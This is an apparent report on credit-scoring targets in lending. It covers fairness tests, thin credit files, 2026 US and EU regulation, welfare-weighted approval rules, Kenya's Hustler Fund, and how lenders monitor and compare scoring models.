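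## What happens to fairness, access and borrowers' welfare when the target is default?

Even if nobody reacted to a credit score, it would rank people only by their risk of default. The default label doesn't record whether a lender treats groups fairly, reaches people whom banks turn away or leaves its borrowers better off. The problem is therefore mostly a misspecified target rather than a Goodhart effect.

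### The same score, different profits

Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of default for each of 500 women and 500 men, and 40 of the women and 60 of the men default. The lender charges them all 20% on one-year loans, due in a single payment. If defaulters repay nothing, the lender earns 10.4% on its loans to women and 5.6% on its loans to men. The prediction is correct for the 1,000 borrowers as a whole but too high for the women, so the lender charges them for more risk than they pose.

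Coots, Bartlett and colleagues turned this idea into a test in *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*. A lender that priced every loan accurately would earn similar returns from every group, so a group that yields higher returns is probably paying too much for its risk. To run the test, a regulator needs repayment records and borrowers' race and gender, but not the lender's model.

The researchers applied it to 79,251 three-year personal loans made in 2019 through a large American online platform, which approves and prices loans automatically. US law bars lenders from recording race or gender for most loans other than mortgages, so the platform estimated them from names and addresses. Coots and colleagues combined each group's payments and calculated an annual internal rate of return. They also estimated what would change if the model could use race and gender:

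| Group | Annual return | Change in approval rate (percentage points) | Change in average interest rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 7.7% | −3 | +0.8 |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3–8.8% | about +1 | little change |
| Men | 8.3% | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Women | 9.1% | +1.5 | little change |

By this measure, Black borrowers and men received better terms than their risk justified, and women received worse ones. The platform withheld its own risk score, so the researchers trained a substitute on the same data. The substitute underestimated Black borrowers' risk and slightly overestimated women's. The platform's prices showed the same pattern, because among people charged the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

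The platform aims for higher returns on riskier loans, but this doesn't explain the gaps, because Black borrowers and men were among the riskiest borrowers and the platform's target returns for them were among the highest. The gaps also don't seem to arise from Black and male applicants shopping around more and accepting only good offers, because the same gaps appeared when the researchers estimated the returns if everyone had taken the first offer.

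Returns also depend on early repayment and on how much the lender recovers after a default. The lender can therefore earn different profits from different groups even if the model predicts every borrower's default risk correctly, so a regulator who finds a gap in returns still has to find its cause.

### Comparing default rates or approval rates instead

Two groups of borrowers can default at different rates even when the lender applies the same standard to both. Suppose a lender knows everybody's risk exactly and approves anyone below 10%. In one group, half of the approved borrowers have a 2% risk and half have an 8% risk, so the default rate is 5%. In another, half have a 7% risk and half have a 9% risk, so the default rate is 8%. A regulator who compared only the default rates might wrongly conclude that the lender had set a lower bar for the second group.

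Coots and colleagues' test largely avoids this problem. If the lender prices each loan to earn 8% on average, it charges 10.2% to someone with a 2% risk of default and 18.7% to someone with a 9% risk. Its returns are then the same in both groups, so the test correctly finds nothing wrong.

Approval rates are easier to compare but harder to interpret. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2024) describes the most common definition of fairness as an equal chance of approval for each group, which ignores any difference in risk. A stricter approach compares only people in the same risk class. The paper reports more than twenty definitions in the machine-learning literature, some mathematically incompatible.

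Hurlin and colleagues also propose statistical tests to replace rules of thumb, such as the American employment guideline that treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact. In a sample of retail borrowers, most of their models passed the tests once they removed gender from the inputs, but some highly non-linear models still failed. Giving every applicant the same value for one variable could fix a failing model with little loss of accuracy.

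The profit test can't replace these comparisons, because it covers only loans the lender made. Coots and colleagues acknowledge that a lender could refuse a random share of minority applicants, offer fair terms to the others, and still pass the test.

### Thin credit files

A lender can also turn away good payers because it knows too little about them. Suppose that in each of two groups, 80% of people have a 4% risk of default and 20% have a 34% risk, for an average of 10%. The first group has long credit histories, so the lender's score can separate the low-risk people from the high-risk ones. The second has almost no credit history, so everyone in it gets a predicted risk of 10%. The predictions are calibrated in both groups. But if the lender approves people with a predicted risk below 8%, it accepts 80% of the first group and nobody from the second.

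A profit test would not detect this, because the lender has no loans to the second group. The effect also depends on the cut-off. A lender that accepted risks of up to 12% would approve everyone in the second group, including the people with a 34% risk.

*Credit Scores* finds that the conventional American score performs worse for young, low-income and minority borrowers, who more often have thin files. It also cites an official estimate that 11% of American consumers have no score, and these people are concentrated in the same groups. The study's credit files contain ZIP codes but not race, so its evidence on minority borrowers is indirect.

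Some of the damage seems to come from how the score uses the data. Length of credit history accounts for 15% of the variation in the conventional score, but 8% in the study's machine-learning model. New credit and credit mix each account for 10% in the conventional score and 5% in the model. Young people tend to have short histories and to need new credit, so a score that weights these factors heavily will rank them lower. The model ranked young and low-income people higher than the conventional score did, and improved accuracy most for the groups that the conventional score served worst.

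These gains came from predicting the same default label better. The study reaches a more optimistic conclusion than the earlier mortgage study *How Costly is Noise?* about how much a better algorithm can do with poor data, though no algorithm can learn much about someone whose credit file is empty.

### What the law required in late 2026

US law has long distinguished two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means basing a decision on a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Kesari and Verstraete (2025), in *Stories, Statistics, and the Regulation of Alternative Data*, point out that the law forbids this even if the characteristic predicts repayment. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a group without a legitimate business reason. According to Coots and colleagues, the only business reason courts have accepted is creditworthiness, which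 makes a model that predicts default easier to defend than one that predicts how much a customer is willing to pay.

The two rules are hard to satisfy together on the platform's loans. Prices that overcharge women relative to their risk could count as disparate impact, but the simplest correction is to give the model each borrower's gender, which is disparate treatment.

In 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) largely stopped enforcing rules against disparate impact in lending. Its Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had included an "effects test" for disparate impact since 1977. A rule issued on 22 April removed the test and stated that the Act doesn't recognise disparate-impact liability, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).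 By then the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

A lender therefore has less reason to do what the investigators of Upstart did and look for an equally accurate model with a smaller racial gap. That could change again, because the rule is being challenged in court. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a lawsuit that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed on 29 October. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that it is the second suit against the rule. Courts have also recognised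 disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, which the CFPB's rule doesn't amend.

The rule also restricts lenders that choose to widen access. Under special purpose credit programs, a lender may design loans for a group that has had trouble getting credit, but it may no longer define that group by race, colour, national origin or sex.

The European Union's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud, as the leasing industry's federation Leaseurope explains. The resulting obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law has moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The same law widens the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, which should make it easier for European lenders to find out how their models treat different groups.

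### Giving borrowers' welfare a weight

A lender that cares about what a loan does for the borrower needs a second prediction. Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, give each applicant two scores, the expected profit P and the expected change in welfare W. The lender approves the loan if

(1 − α)P + αW ≥ 0

The weight α runs from 0, for a lender that considers only profit, to 1, for one that considers only welfare. In the lending example, a repaid loan earns 1 and a default loses 4. P is therefore 1 − 5d for a borrower whose chance of default is d, and a lender with α = 0 approves risks of up to 20%.

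Suppose Nora wants a loan to repair the sewing machine she earns her living with. Omar already owes money to four lenders and would repay this loan by borrowing from a fifth. The welfare scores here are invented, and the last three columns give the lender's combined score.

| | Risk of default | P | W | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 22% | −0.10 | +0.5 | −0.10 (declined) | +0.05 (approved) | +0.14 (approved) |
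| Omar | 10% | +0.50 | −1.0 | +0.50 (approved) | +0.13 (approved) | −0.10 (declined) |

A default model ranks Omar above Nora, whatever the cut-off. If the lender gives borrowers' welfare a small weight, it approves both, and if it gives welfare a larger weight, it approves only Nora.

The difficulty is that lenders can predict welfare much less well than profit. Suppose only a fifth of the variation in the welfare scores is real, the rest is noise, and the average effect of a loan is zero. The best estimate for Nora is then 0.1, not 0.5. At α = 0.25 her combined score falls to −0.05, and the lender should decline her. Rolf and colleagues prove that their rule makes the best use of the two scores if both are calibrated, which means that this kind of shrinking has already been done. Compared with a lender that knew the true values, the loss is at most

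(1 − α) × average error in P + α × average error in W

Using a very inaccurate welfare score can reduce welfare. Rolf and colleagues tested the method on the harvesting of abalone, a shellfish, where "welfare" meant sparing the young ones. A model trained on 33 animals still gave a useful trade-off, but with 16, putting any weight on the welfare score reduced welfare. In a second test, on 39,817 YouTube videos, they started from the policy that maximised engagement. At first, a 1.1% gain in average quality required only a 0.1% loss of engagement. Much further along, a 0.3% gain in quality required a 5.2% loss.

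Rolf and colleagues' lending example infers borrowers' welfare from a fairness rule instead of measuring it. The example uses 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, and the rule limits the gap in approval rates between Black and white applicants. They show that any such rule is equivalent to adding welfare points for some applicants and subtracting them for others. A lender might meet the rule by accepting an expected loss of up to 0.2 on loans to Black applicants and requiring an expected profit of at least 0.05 on loans to white applicants. It would then approve Black applicants with a default risk of up to 24% and white applicants with a risk of up to 19%. If profit and welfare are weighted equally, the lender is acting as if a loan at the cutoff were worth +0.2 in welfare to a Black borrower and −0.05 to a white one.

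This usefully makes the cost of a fairness rule explicit, but it assumes that approval is good for the borrower. Someone with a 24% risk of default may end up worse off with the loan. Rolf and colleagues cite earlier work on how fairness constraints can harm the people they are meant to help.

### What repayment leaves out about the borrower

Repayment is weak evidence that a loan helped. *Risk, Data, Alignment* cites a World Bank finding that 32% of Kenyan adults borrow from mobile-money providers. Critics accuse digital lenders there of charging annual rates over 100% and of shaming debtors in public. Some borrowers repay one digital loan by taking out another, but the first lender still counts its loan as a success.

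A default can also harm the borrower far more than the lender. By 2020, Kenya's credit bureaus had negative listings for more than 2.6 million people, about 15% of whom owed less than $2. According to a Kenyan official, a listing lasts seven years. A lender that minimises its own losses has no reason to consider the harm a listing does to the borrower.

To measure the effect of a loan, a lender would need to know how the same people would have fared without it. Lenders can approve some applicants at random to learn about default risk, and they could use the same approvals to estimate this. A lender could survey those borrowers and similar applicants it declined, asking both groups about income, savings and missed meals. But with 80 random approvals, it could reliably detect only effects of about a third of a standard deviation or more, which is large for a small loan.

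### Kenya's Hustler Fund

The Kenyan government launched the Hustler Fund in November 2022 to lend to "hustlers", people who live from small businesses and informal work. They borrow by phone, and a new borrower can start with a 14-day loan of 500 shillings (about $4). Banks and phone companies run the fund and use their data to score applicants.

*Risk, Data, Alignment* cites an engineering manager at one of the phone companies, who said that existing scores excluded most of the population and that some people qualified for only 100 shillings. The fund's designers therefore ignored two signals that other lenders relied on, sports betting and the amount of money moving through an account. The fund also didn't report defaulters to the credit bureaus, a policy the president announced himself.

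A Kenyan civil rights group reported default rates as high as 68.3% and called on the government to scrap the fund, citing gaps in regulation and political compromise. The engineering manager said repayment was well below 40%, compared with about 60% for mobile loans generally. If 68.3% of borrowers repaid nothing, a lender would have to charge the others 215% on each loan to get its money back.

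Susan Auma Mang'eni, the official responsible for small businesses, defended the fund in 2025 as a response to market failures in credit access. She said that banks treat the almost 17 million Kenyans who work in the informal sector as high-risk, so many of them turn to digital lenders that charge up to 10% a day. She also said the fund had 26 million borrowers, of whom 5 million were repaying "really well".

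The two sides are judging the fund by different goals. A default rate of 68.3% would be disastrous for a commercial lender, but a public fund may accept losses to find good payers whom other lenders wouldn't try. Finding five million reliable borrowers would be a considerable success if other lenders had turned them away, but the figure doesn't show whether they had. The number of borrowers is also only a proxy for access. It includes people who could have borrowed elsewhere, and it would be just as high if the loans had left everyone worse off.

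The default rate also cannot show whether dropping the two signals was a mistake, because the fund removed a penalty for defaulting at the same time, and many people may have seen the loans as a gift from the government. The engineering manager said businesses in the consortium saw the fund "as a political promise, not as a business decision". To separate these causes, the fund could have scored everyone with and without the two signals, lent to a random group that the model with the signals would have rejected, and compared repayment under the same penalties.

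### Should lenders leave social aims to policy?

One response is that a lender should predict risk as well as it can and leave social aims to governments. A lender knows a lot about repayment but little about welfare. If it builds a subsidy into its score, nobody can easily see who pays for it or how much. For example, the Hustler Fund's losses could result from wider access, poor scoring, or both. And in *Credit Scores*, better prediction of default alone improved the standing of young and low-income borrowers.

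Governments can pursue the same aims without changing the score. In Rolf and colleagues' example, a public subsidy of 0.1 for each loan to a small business would raise the break-even risk from 20% to 22%. A lender that considered only profit would then be willing to lend to Nora. Voters could see the cost, and the government could withdraw the subsidy if surveys showed that the loans did no good.

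This argument is strong for welfare and public mandates if a government is willing to act, but weaker for harm that the lender itself causes. A subsidy for Nora would not stop a profitable loan to Omar, and his lender may be the only one able to see that he is borrowing to repay other debts. A government could forbid such loans, but the lender would still have to look for more than the risk of default.

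Fairness also remains a concern under this argument. A model that overestimates women's risk predicts badly, so even a lender that cares only about accuracy has a reason to correct it. United States law forbids the most direct correction, which is to let the model use the applicant's sex.

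## How do lenders find out that a target no longer serves its purpose?

Lenders find out mostly by watching what happens after a scorecard goes live. They can learn within weeks that their applicants have changed, and within months that the score has stopped predicting default. Learning that default no longer tracks the lender's goals takes longest, and this can happen while the quicker checks show nothing wrong.

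### When the applicants change

Lenders commonly monitor their applicants with the population stability index (PSI). They divide the scores into bands, then compare the share of applicants in each band today (actual) with the share when they built the scorecard (expected):

PSI = Σ (actual − expected) × ln(actual / expected)

Suppose applicants were originally split evenly between two bands, and 60% now fall into the upper one. The upper band adds 0.1 × ln(0.6/0.5), or 0.018, to the population stability index (PSI), and the lower band adds −0.1 × ln(0.4/0.5), or 0.022, for a total of about 0.04. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 is harmless, and lenders should investigate a value above 0.25.

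The rule of thumb ignores the number of applicants. With ten equal bands, chance alone produces an average PSI of nearly 0.1 when there are 100 applicants in a month, and about 0.001 when there are 10,000. PSI also depends on the baseline. If the upper of two bands grows by two percentage points a month, from 50% to 74% of applicants over a year, a lender that compares each month with the one before will get a PSI of about 0.002 every time. Comparing the final month with the original applicants gives a PSI of 0.25.

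The index gives an early warning because it needs no repayment records. But it would also be 0.04 if 60% of applicants were in the lower band, so it doesn't show whether scores rose or fell, or why. More people may have high scores because the lender advertised to teachers, because wages rose, or because applicants learned what the score rewards. Lenders can narrow this down by calculating the same index for each input. If card balances fell sharply after a website published a tip about them, while incomes and job histories stayed the same, manipulation becomes a more likely explanation, though lenders need repayment records to tell whether these applicants are safer.

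### When the score stops predicting default

To check calibration, a lender compares predicted and actual defaults in each score band. If it made 1,000 loans with a predicted risk of 4%, it expects 40 defaults. If 58 borrowers default, chance is an unlikely explanation. If the prediction were accurate and the loans defaulted independently, the probability of at least 58 defaults would be well under 1%. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because a factory closure or a recession hits many borrowers at once.

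The pattern of errors helps identify the cause. If defaults exceed predictions by a similar proportion in every score band, the economy may have weakened. If the excess comes almost entirely from people who paid down a credit card just before applying, the lender should examine the model's card balance input.

Lenders also draw loss curves, which follow the loans made in each month as they age. This table gives the share of loans that had ever fallen 30 days behind, as of 1 January 2026:

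| Loans made in | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 9 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (average) | 1.0% | 2.5% | 3.8% | 4.9% |
| January 2025 | 1.0% | 2.6% | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| April 2025 | 1.1% | 2.6% | 3.8% | |
| July 2025 | 1.9% | 4.4% | | |
| October 2025 | 2.0% | | | |

Loans made from July onwards are going bad almost twice as fast as earlier loans did at the same age. The economy is an unlikely cause, because borrowers who took out loans in January went through the same autumn and fell behind at the usual rate. The cause is more probably a change in who applied or in how the lender chose among them.

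A single arrears figure for the whole loan book would hide this problem, especially at a growing lender. If the lender made 10,000 loans in January and 10,000 in October, and 5.0% of the January loans and 2.0% of the October loans have fallen behind, the combined figure is 3.5%. This is lower than January's 5.0% only because October's loans have had so little time to fall behind.

### When default stops tracking the lender's goal

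Now suppose a competitor starts to offer cheap refinancing to people with high credit scores. Many of the lender's safest borrowers accept and repay early. The lender loses $6,000 on each default and spends $200 to find each borrower:

| | Upper band, last year | Upper band, this year | Lower band, both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted default rate | 2% | 2% | 8% |
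| Actual default rate | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| Revenue per repaid loan | $600 | $250 | $900 |
| Profit per loan | $268 | −$75 | $148 |

The PSI is zero, the predictions are exactly right, and the Gini hasn't changed, but if the lender makes equal numbers of loans in the two bands, its average profit per loan has fallen from $208 to about $37. If it responds by raising its cut-off, it will turn away borrowers who are still profitable and keep the ones it loses money on.

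The label never recorded early repayment, so the target was misspecified from the start. The omission did little harm until the competitor used credit scores to decide which borrowers to approach, and the harm that followed is a Goodhart effect.

Lenders can calculate profit by score band, but final profits are known late. Until then, they can watch for early signs, such as the share of borrowers in each band who have repaid in full by the sixth month. Some lenders publish estimated returns. In Upstart's *Q4 and Full Year 2025 Earnings Call* (2026), co-founder Paul Gu reported that loans from the last 12 quarters had returned an average of 6.08 percentage points more than US government bonds, and that every quarter's loans had returned at least 2.7 points more. The newest loans still had most of their term to run, so these returns must be partly forecasts. A quarterly average can also hide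 a score band that loses money.

Goals other than profit can also suffer while predictions improve. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compared models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. A neural network predicted default better than a logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.792 against 0.734. But its disparate-impact ratio, which compares the approval rates of a disadvantaged group and everyone else, was lower, at 0.58 against 0.67. A lender that monitored only the AUC would have missed this drop. The lower ratio alone doesn't prove that the network was unfair, but it gives the lender a reason to investigate. A version trained to make its predictions less informative about group membership reached a ratio of 0.84 and an AUC of 0.765, so improving on the logistic regression's accuracy didn't require a lower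 ratio.

### Trying a new model beside the old one

When a lender considers replacing a scorecard, the most informative applicants are those on whom the old and new models disagree. Suppose 10,000 people apply and each model would approve 7,000 of them:

| Approved by | People | Default rate | Revenue if repaid | Expected profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 6,500 | 5% | $900 | $555 |
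| Old model only | 500 | 9% | $1,100 | $461 |
| New model only | 500 | 4% | $400 | $144 |

The new model would prevent 25 defaults but reduce the lender's profit by $158,500. The 6,500 people approved under both models don't affect the choice between them, provided the lender offers these people the same terms either way.

A cautious lender first has the old and new models both score every applicant, while the old one still makes the decisions. This costs almost nothing and shows how often the models disagree, and about which applicants. But the lender makes no loans to the 500 people whom only the new model would approve, so it doesn't learn how those loans would have turned out.

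Lenders can compare a new model with the current one in a champion–challenger trial, in which they use the new model to decide on a random share of applications. With the figures in the table, the two models' profits differ by only about $23 per approved loan, so a lender would need roughly 70,000 loans under each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need far fewer if it compared only the loans that one model would approve and the other would reject, because profits there differ by $317 per loan. About 450 loans approved only by the new model and 450 approved only by the current one would be enough. The lender could collect them by approving everyone whom either model accepts until 9,000 people have applied.

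Averages can mislead when two models approve different people. A footnote in Upstart's *2025 Access to Credit Report* describes a model that approves everyone another model does, at the same interest rates, plus some additional applicants at the highest rate. Its average rate is higher, although nobody approved by both models pays more. If 100 people pay 15% and this model adds 25 people at 36%, the average rises to 19.2%. Default rates can mislead in the same way, so a lender should compare the models on the same applicants.

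A trial is better at exposing a misspecified target than at exposing a Goodhart effect. While the lender uses the new model for only 5% of applications, few applicants or brokers have reason to learn what raises its scores. They may start to respond only after the lender adopts it for everybody. As a precaution, the lender can keep using the old model for a random 5% of applicants after the launch. A recession would raise defaults in both groups, whereas gaming an input that raises scores only in the new model would mainly raise defaults among the loans that model approved.

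### Bad incentives or bad luck?

Even a clear rise in defaults doesn't show whether somebody wanted the risk. Suppose a lender predicted that 8% of its subprime borrowers would default, and 12% did. A recession may have caught the lender by surprise, or the lender may have wanted these borrowers' business and so built a model that underestimated their risk. When a sales team helps design a bank's scorecard, the board faces the same uncertainty about the team's motives.

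Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, treat the regulation of lenders' models as a game between a regulator and a lender. The regulator sets rules for the models and announces how it will audit them. The lender then builds a model from its data, uses it in an economy that may differ from the one the data came from, and faces the audit. The regulator doesn't know which lenders have bad incentives, and it sees only a simplified description of a complex model.

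Blattner and colleagues find that punishing lenders whenever defaults are high is generally not the best policy. An honest lender can't control the economy, so it protects itself by refusing anyone whose loan might look like a mistake in a recession, including many people who would have repaid. Models simple enough to inspect completely adapt less well to the data, so allowing only those models is worthwhile only if lenders' incentives are bad enough relative to the uncertainty about the economy.

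They recommend letting lenders use complex models but examining the parts that a lender with bad incentives would most want to distort. For the subprime lender, an auditor could fit its own model to the data the lender had at the time. If that model also predicts 8%, the lender was probably unlucky, but if it predicts 11%, the lender should explain why its own prediction was lower. A general summary of which inputs matter most across all applicants could easily miss the distortion.

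Blattner and colleagues tested the idea on credit reports of Americans who had just opened a credit card. They built a neural network to be as discriminatory as possible without losing too much accuracy, then required it to pass different audits. An audit based on a general summary cut the excess gap between groups by more than 40%, while one aimed at inputs closely related to group membership cut it by more than half, a useful but modest improvement. The audits used a model built only to predict default as well as possible as their standard, so such a model would have passed even if default was an incomplete measure of the lender's goals.

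### Scorecards in Nairobi

Lenders rarely let outsiders watch them discover that a scorecard doesn't work. But for *Risk, Data, Alignment*, Daniel Mwesigwa spent February to November 2025 among startups, banks and phone companies in Nairobi and interviewed 30 people.

One startup, which the study calls Moonshot, builds credit scores for other lenders. Its very simple first model for new borrowers used the total money that had moved through a person's accounts in the last six months, and perhaps a measure of how much the outflows varied. The team assumed that someone who handled 1.5 million shillings would certainly repay a first loan of 500 shillings. A staff member recalled that borrowers repaid only about 20% of the loans.

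He concluded that people with a lot of cash didn't mind the small penalties, borrowed from five or six lenders at once and repaid whichever they felt like first. Nobody tested this explanation, but the experiment showed that being able to repay isn't the same as being willing to. This was a misspecified proxy, since borrowers had had no chance to react to the score. Finding this out cost Moonshot little because the loans were tiny. Some digital loans in Kenya last only a week, so a lender can learn from them far sooner than from a car loan.

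Moonshot then surveyed borrowers and replaced the yes-or-no decision with a credit limit. Someone who could afford 20,000 shillings but had a worrying history started with less and could earn the full amount by repaying. Borrowers could try to manipulate the new design too, by raising their limits without being good risks. Moonshot looked for signs of this, such as one phone making 20 applications in ten days under four different numbers. But many poorer and rural Kenyans share phones, so this check could penalise the people the score was meant to reach.

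A data scientist at a large bank described a more direct defence against customers who had worked out that frequent transactions raised their limits. The bank now takes 85% of the final score from the credit bureau and only 15% from its internal score, and caps loans at what the customer can afford. If a customer pushes the internal score up by 40 points out of 100, the final score rises by only six. These limits reduce the damage without measuring it, and they discard useful information about customers who transact a lot because their business is doing well.

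Another large bank had at least 25 models and updated the ones for existing customers every month. Moonshot had at least 15 but updated them less regularly, preferring to rely on its understanding of how borrowers think. Frequent updates help when the link between the data and default changes, but they don't fix a label that leaves out what the lender wants, because each new version is trained to predict the same label.

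The bank staff whom Mwesigwa met were also puzzled by their metrics. A product lead with over two decades of experience had seen default rates of 15–30% on loans approved with scorecards whose Ginis were 0.80 to 0.85. The study treats these figures as incompatible, suggesting that such a Gini should mean default rates of 3–6%. But if 40% of applicants were bad payers and the bank approved 70% of applicants, about 21% of its loans could default even with a Gini of 0.80. The Ginis may still have been wrong, as 0.80 looks suspiciously high next to the 0.3 that a data scientist at a large bank considered decent for new applicants. Comparing predicted and actual defaults in each score band would have been a better way to check the scorecards than debating the Gini.

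The product lead also doubted that a high default rate meant failure. In the mass market, he said, 20% of new borrowers won't repay, but the other 80% tend to keep repaying and become regular customers. Suppose a lender makes 100 loans of $10, earns $1 on each one repaid and loses the full $10 on each of the rest. It loses $120 on the first round. If the 80 good payers then borrow twice more and always repay, it ends up $40 ahead. A scorecard that loses money on first loans can therefore be worth using, although the result depends heavily on how reliably those customers come back.

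### When Upstart's model reacted to the economy

The American lender Upstart designs its model to respond to changes in the economy. It also publishes an index of how much current conditions raise or lower defaults. The index averaged about 0.8 in 2021 and was above 1.4 for most of 2025, so statistically identical loans were 43% less likely to default in 2021. The index separates the economy's effect from the borrower's own risk, which an ordinary calibration check does not do.

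Upstart's first-quarter regulatory filing, *Form 10-Q* (2025), listed as an uncertainty whether the company could adjust its models to economic conditions in time. In the third quarter, the model detected signs of rising risk, which led to fewer approvals and higher interest rates. Upstart (2025) told investors that its conversion rate, the share of applications that become loans, fell from 23.9% to 20.6%. Over the same period, applications rose by more than 30%, to over two million. At the previous conversion rate, Upstart would have made about 69,000 more loans that quarter.

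The company said in a press release that the model was "performing exactly as designed". Gu was more guarded, according to American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals*. He attributed the model's behaviour partly to real economic volatility, but also to the model's design and to sampling variance, meaning chance differences in its data. An analyst found the explanation confusing and at odds with the wider market. The risk signals soon returned to normal.

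So the model may have raised a false alarm, but even Upstart would struggle to prove it, because loans that were never made under an overcautious model have no repayment records. The 19.4% conversion rate Upstart reported the next quarter doesn't settle the matter either. It can't be compared with the earlier 20.6% because Upstart had changed the definition that quarter, according to Reportify's *Upstart(UPST)* (2026).

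Upstart has since partly made up for the missing records by training its model M25 also on loans that past applicants took from other lenders. According to Upstart, M25 and another model update that quarter improved accuracy over a textbook model by about one percentage point on its own past loans, and by more than 100 times as much on loans made by other lenders. These figures use Upstart's own measure of accuracy, and other lenders' loans have different terms. But the difference suggests that a lender testing only on its own customers can miss most of what is wrong with its model.

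The same call also shows the risk of relying on any single measure. Upstart's contribution margin, the share of fee revenue left after the direct costs of its loans, fell by four percentage points in a quarter. Management attributed this mainly to giving more weight to customers' long-term value when setting prices. If so, the margin fell because the company had changed its goal. But the promised profits lie in the future, so a wrong explanation could excuse a real decline for years.

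### What regulators require

On 17 April 2026, three American banking regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) advises banks to state a model's purpose clearly at the start, have independent experts challenge the model, and compare its output with real outcomes "relative to model objectives and business use". If the model performs poorly, the bank should consider adjusting or rebuilding it. The guidance also covers models that banks buy from other companies.

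The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and regulators won't criticise a bank simply for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, also withdrew separate 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The three regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use AI.

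The guidance never tells a bank to question whether default is the right target, though it warns that an accurate model can be risky if the bank misuses it. The checks a bank needs depend largely on how it states the model's purpose. A calibration check may be enough if the purpose is to predict 90-day arrears within 12 months, but if the purpose is to choose profitable, lawful loans, the bank has to look at profits and at how it treats different groups.

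The EU AI Act's duties on credit scoring, by contrast, will become binding on 2 December 2027. The law that postponed them took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Mills (2026) reported in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the law left the duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight unchanged.

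The Act's article on data governance, as adopted in 2024, covers the assumptions developers make about what their data are supposed to measure. A regulator could use this to ask why a lender treats a missed payment as a sign of poor creditworthiness. But the Act's risk-management rules concern health, safety and fundamental rights. A lender might therefore have to explain a label that misjudges women's risk, but the Act wouldn't require it to explain one that only leaves out profit.

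## Does training on profit instead of default solve the problem?

Training on profit solves part of the problem. Profit is closer than default to what most lenders want, but a lender still has to choose how to measure it, and that measure can fail too. The simplest way to take profit into account doesn't require a new label, only a change in how the lender uses the default model's predictions.

### Changing the decision rule

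A lender that sets each loan's cut-off at its break-even default risk already accounts for the loan's price and the loss on a default. That risk is R/(R + L), where R is the profit if the loan is repaid and L is the loss if it defaults. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the same formula for any yes-or-no prediction whose mistakes have known costs.

This cut-off suits a lender with enough money for every worthwhile loan. If money is scarce, each loan must also earn more than the lender could get by lending the same amount to somebody else. A lender that wants to grow may accept a little less. Suppose the loan is for an amount S, the lender could earn a net return of h on other loans, and it values an extra customer at v. It should then approve the loan if the risk of default is no higher than

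(R + v − hS) / (R + L)

Borrower B, who brings in $900 if they repay and costs $6,000 if they default, had a break-even default risk of 13%. If the loan is for $10,000, h is 3% and v is $50, the highest acceptable risk falls to 9.4%. The lender can change h or v when its funding or plans change, without retraining the model.

The formula works only if the predicted risks are calibrated. If they aren't, the lender can try many cut-offs on past loans and keep the most profitable one. *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (2025) calculated profits at different cut-offs for two default models, one using human-written assessments of borrowers and the other using versions that ChatGPT had refined. The lender earned less with the ChatGPT model if it rejected only a few borrowers, but more once it rejected over 70, and the gain was largest at about 350–380 rejections.

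### Making expensive mistakes count for more

Ordinary training treats a missed default on a $1,000 loan like one on a $20,000 loan. Cost-sensitive training weights each mistake by what it costs the lender. If correct decisions cost nothing, the cost of the decision on loan i is

yᵢ(1 − dᵢ) × Sᵢ × LGD + (1 − yᵢ)dᵢ × (rᵢ − a)

Here yᵢ is 1 if the borrower defaults, dᵢ is 1 if the lender declines the loan, Sᵢ is the loan's size and LGD is the loss given default. Declining a good payer costs the lender the profit rᵢ, minus the profit a that it expects from lending to an average applicant instead. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues, 2025) includes such a replacement customer in its costs for credit.

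Suppose a $10,000 loan earns the lender $900 if the borrower repays and loses 75% of the principal if the borrower defaults. An average replacement customer has a 90% chance of earning the lender $600 and a 10% chance of losing it $5,000, so the expected profit from a replacement, a, is $40. Approving a defaulter then costs $7,500 and declining a good payer costs $860 ($900 minus $40), so the missed default counts 8.7 times as much. If the lender has enough money to serve both customers, a should be zero.

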